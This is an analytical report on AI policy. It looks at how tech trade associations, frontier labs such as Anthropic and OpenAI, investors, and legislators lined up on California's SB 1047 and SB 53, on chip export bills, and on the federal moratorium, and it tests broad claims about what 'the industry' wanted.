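| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Google, Nvidia, OpenAI; Anthropic until September 2026 | Opposed three bills on chip exports | Anthropic supported them and resigned |

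The memberships date from different years, so a company may not have belonged when its association took the position shown. Members of the same association can also disagree. TechNet announced Anthropic as a member alongside SV Angel, the venture firm Ron Conway founded, and Conway and Anthropic later gave to opposite sides in the midterms.

Anthropic's resignation from ITI is the clearest public protest by a member. ITI had asked Congress in a letter to strip the three export bills from the annual defense bill. One would require companies to track their AI chips to prevent smuggling, and another would give Congress time to review some sales to hostile countries. An ITI spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the letter reflected a "broad consensus position" among members. That was probably true, and Anthropic's departure strengthened the consensus among the remaining members but left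 ITI less representative of the industry. But the dispute was about chips, and Anthropic does not appear to have left TechNet over SB 53.

When a trade association supports a bill, it is hard to tell whether a member that says nothing supports it too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* also covers Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The list includes Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as the trade associations TechNet and ITI. It does not include Google, which belongs to both associations. Google may have wanted the bill and left the lobbying to its associations, or it may not have wanted the bill.

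Opponents of a bill within an industry do not necessarily want the same changes. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that the bill's focus on large developers would miss small ones with dangerous models, such as DeepSeek. The associations also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Andreessen Horowitz's staff, however, had recommended exempting companies with low revenue, so a legislator who satisfied the associations on thresholds would have angered the investors.

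A trade group's membership count can also overstate how many companies a bill would affect. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed SB 53, told Newsom that it represents more than 1,200 companies when it asked him in August 2025 to veto several AI bills (CTA, 2025). SB 53's main duties would have applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned over $500 million a year, and very few of the association's members could have met both conditions.

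The associations sometimes defend a member they disagree with. In March 2026, after the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and two other groups signed a letter asking the White House to reconsider, according to CCIA (2026). They warned about the effects of designating "any one American company" this way. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) noted that the groups represented Google and Apple, among others. Any company that sells to the government could imagine itself in Anthropic's position, so the groups could agree on this letter much more easily than on a safety bill.

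### How sponsors and opponents used the split

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier safety bills, used both the industry's opposition and its support. In 2024, some critics accused large technology companies of drafting SB 1047 to hurt their competitors. Wiener replied that those companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly," and cited TechNet's opposition, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

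A year later, Anthropic backed Wiener's SB 53. Wiener told KQED that it could be hard to predict where AI companies would come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic." This was generous, since the company had not fully supported his previous bill, and Amodei told the same reporter that he'd had "mixed feelings" about that bill.

Anthropic's support was most useful as evidence that companies could afford to comply. Amodei said that Anthropic already did this kind of safety testing while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could too. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn voluntary promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Its press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quoted the heads of two AI start-ups, Elicit and Scorecard, to answer the claim that safety laws hurt small companies. These endorsements make it harder for a rival to claim that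 the duties are impossible to meet, but they are much weaker evidence that the duties would prevent a catastrophe.

Wiener sometimes exaggerated the industry's unity himself. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled that the heads of the major labs had promised governments they would test their models, but he said of his attempt to put this into law that "now they all hate that." But Musk had endorsed SB 1047, and Anthropic had cautiously favored its final version. Earlier in the interview, Wiener said that start-up founders and people working at AI labs had first asked him to take up AI safety.

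Opponents made two arguments against a company that disagreed with the rest of its industry. ITI made roughly the first in its reply to Anthropic over chips, that a single firm does not represent the industry. David Sacks made the second after SB 53 passed, arguing that the firm's support showed it would profit from the law. Amodei had anticipated that charge, telling KQED five weeks before Sacks's attack that Anthropic did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition."

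The first answer is fair when someone cites Anthropic as proof that the industry supports a bill, but it doesn't rebut Anthropic's evidence about cost. The second is hard to disprove in the form critics often use. They suspected large companies of writing SB 1047 even though those companies opposed it, and they suspected Anthropic because it supported SB 53. If both support and opposition count as signs of capture, a company's position can't show whether the charge is true.

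No governor or legislator seems to have publicly given the industry's division as the reason for a decision. KQED thought Anthropic's endorsement might help persuade Newsom to sign SB 53. But when he signed it, he said the bill balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. An endorsement from a company the law would regulate may still have made signing easier, and so may the amendments, which had removed much of what the industry disliked.

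### The coalitions by late 2026

The coalition behind SB 53 was much broader than Anthropic and the AI safety groups. Its registered supporters included California's labor federation, the state branch of the service employees' union SEIU, several parents' groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Its support gave the coalition commercial credibility, but most of the other members had their own reasons for backing the bill.

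This helps explain why the safety groups could risk quarreling with Anthropic in October 2026 over its draft federal bill. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, was among the angriest critics. By then the groups also had other sources of money. Guardrails Alliance had just reported $1.65 million in new donations, and another new committee, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending, according to Hashim and Irwin. Both sums are small beside Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, so the safety groups still depended on the company, though less than before.

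Investors and Nvidia sided with the White House against a slowdown. The New York Times counted Jensen Huang, Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among those who wanted to speed AI up, and reported that Trump suggested to Huang in a call at a conference that he was unwilling to intervene in AI development. Chip exports strained the alliance. White House staff gave technical help on the three bills that ITI, whose members include Nvidia, wanted removed from the defense bill. This help was not an endorsement, but it put the administration closer to Anthropic than usual. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass also supported the bills.

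Populists in both parties distrusted both camps. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI firms and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He also wanted work on advanced AI to stop until there was a federal regulator. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in sponsoring a bill to treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over harm the systems cause. These measures would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. Sanders and Hawley agree that government should rein in the AI companies, but their bills would do so in very different ways, and they have not yet backed the same safety bill.

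Alliances also changed with the issue. Y Combinator opposed SB 1047, but its chief executive, Garry Tan, later backed Wiener's BASED Act, which is meant to stop trillion-dollar technology companies from stifling smaller competitors, according to Semafor's *California Sen. Wiener on a new AI bill*. The two positions are compatible for an investor in start-ups.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district includes Palo Alto, said in September 2026 that large AI developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, and that this part of the debate could move quickly, Saxena reported. He was right about disclosure, but agreement on auditing was more limited. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed Illinois's compliance audits, though four trade associations had objected to them. "Third-party auditing" can also mean independent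 evaluation of the models, a stricter check that OpenAI and Anthropic were then fighting over in Massachusetts.

### What research on business unity adds

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark A. Smith tested whether business gets its way when it is united, but not whether it loses when it splits. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which American business was united between the 1950s and the 1990s, then compared what Congress did with public opinion and election results.

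Smith found that even when businesses were united, they did not usually win unless the public was on their side. Businesses tend to unite over issues such as taxes and pollution, which also attract the most news coverage and divide the parties. Voters know more about these issues as a result, so legislators have more reason to follow voters' views. Companies are more likely to win on narrow issues that few people notice.

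Among the AI cases, the federal moratorium fits Smith's theory best. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering it, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee compiled a *List of Supporting Organizations* naming 41 supporters of an unspecified measure, almost certainly the moratorium. The list includes Google, Meta, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, but also the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association. Business was about as united as it gets on AI, and it lost the vote 99 to 1. The moratorium would have blocked state laws on child safety and privacy, issues many voters cared about. That fits Smith's argument, though opposition from Republican governors could also account for much of the result.

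The theory applies less well to the safety bills. Smith studied Congress, while most of these bills were in state legislatures, which get less news coverage. He also focused on issues that united business, but the safety bills divided the companies they would regulate. His findings therefore can't show whether Anthropic's dissent helped SB 53 pass.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also shows that popular bills don't always become law. Wiener said that polls, including one that supporters and opponents ran together, put support for the bill at close to 80 percent in California and higher among technology workers. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted that polls on AI mean much, because most people know little about it. Wiener conceded that voters cared less about AI than about housing or health care, so Newsom may have expected few of them to punish him for the veto. By the autumn of 2026,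 after the breach of Hugging Face, a governor could be less confident that voters would overlook such a veto.

### Testing both claims

"Industry opposes regulation" and "industry wants regulation" are both too vague to be true or false. Specifying the actor, the regulatory text, the action and the date makes these claims easier to check.

The first example below is a Chamber of Progress press release, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which also calls the coalition's letter "the tech industry letter." The second is The New York Times' statement that the AI dispute was "setting technology executives against President Trump, who has rejected their calls to slow down."

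| Question | "Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill" | Technology executives against Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Which actor? | Eight trade, business and policy groups | Mainly Amodei, Altman and Musk |
| Which text? | SB 1047, after the August amendments | An essay by Amodei, and no bill |
| Which action? | A letter asking for a veto | Public statements, and promises to admit outside evaluators |
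| Which date? | August 28, 2024 | Mid-September 2026 |

The press release's title is accurate in that a coalition did ask for a veto of California's AI safety bill, but "the tech industry letter" is an inaccurate description. None of the eight signatories trains frontier models, and two of them, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, are think tanks. In the week before, Musk and Anthropic had both cautiously favored the bill. An article about the same letter had a better headline, which appears on the R Street Institute's own site, *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

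Some groups have signed several such letters, which can make opposition look wider than it is. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and R Street also signed a letter against New York's RAISE Act in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025).

The statement about executives is true of three prominent ones, but The New York Times itself listed Huang and Andreessen on the other side. The statement is also about the pace of development, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the executives wanted the government to regulate them. Amodei did want that, and Altman had endorsed some regulation, but Altman's company was opposing mandatory outside evaluations in Massachusetts, and in May Musk had objected even to a voluntary federal review.

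Some statements about "the industry" don't specify which part of it they describe. Semafor wrote that the tech industry "largely opposed" SB 53. This is fair if it means trade associations, but the frontier labs were divided. In February 2026, Semafor wrote that "the industry is gearing up to spend" because it had failed to get the moratorium. The story was about Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium and was giving $20 million to the other side.
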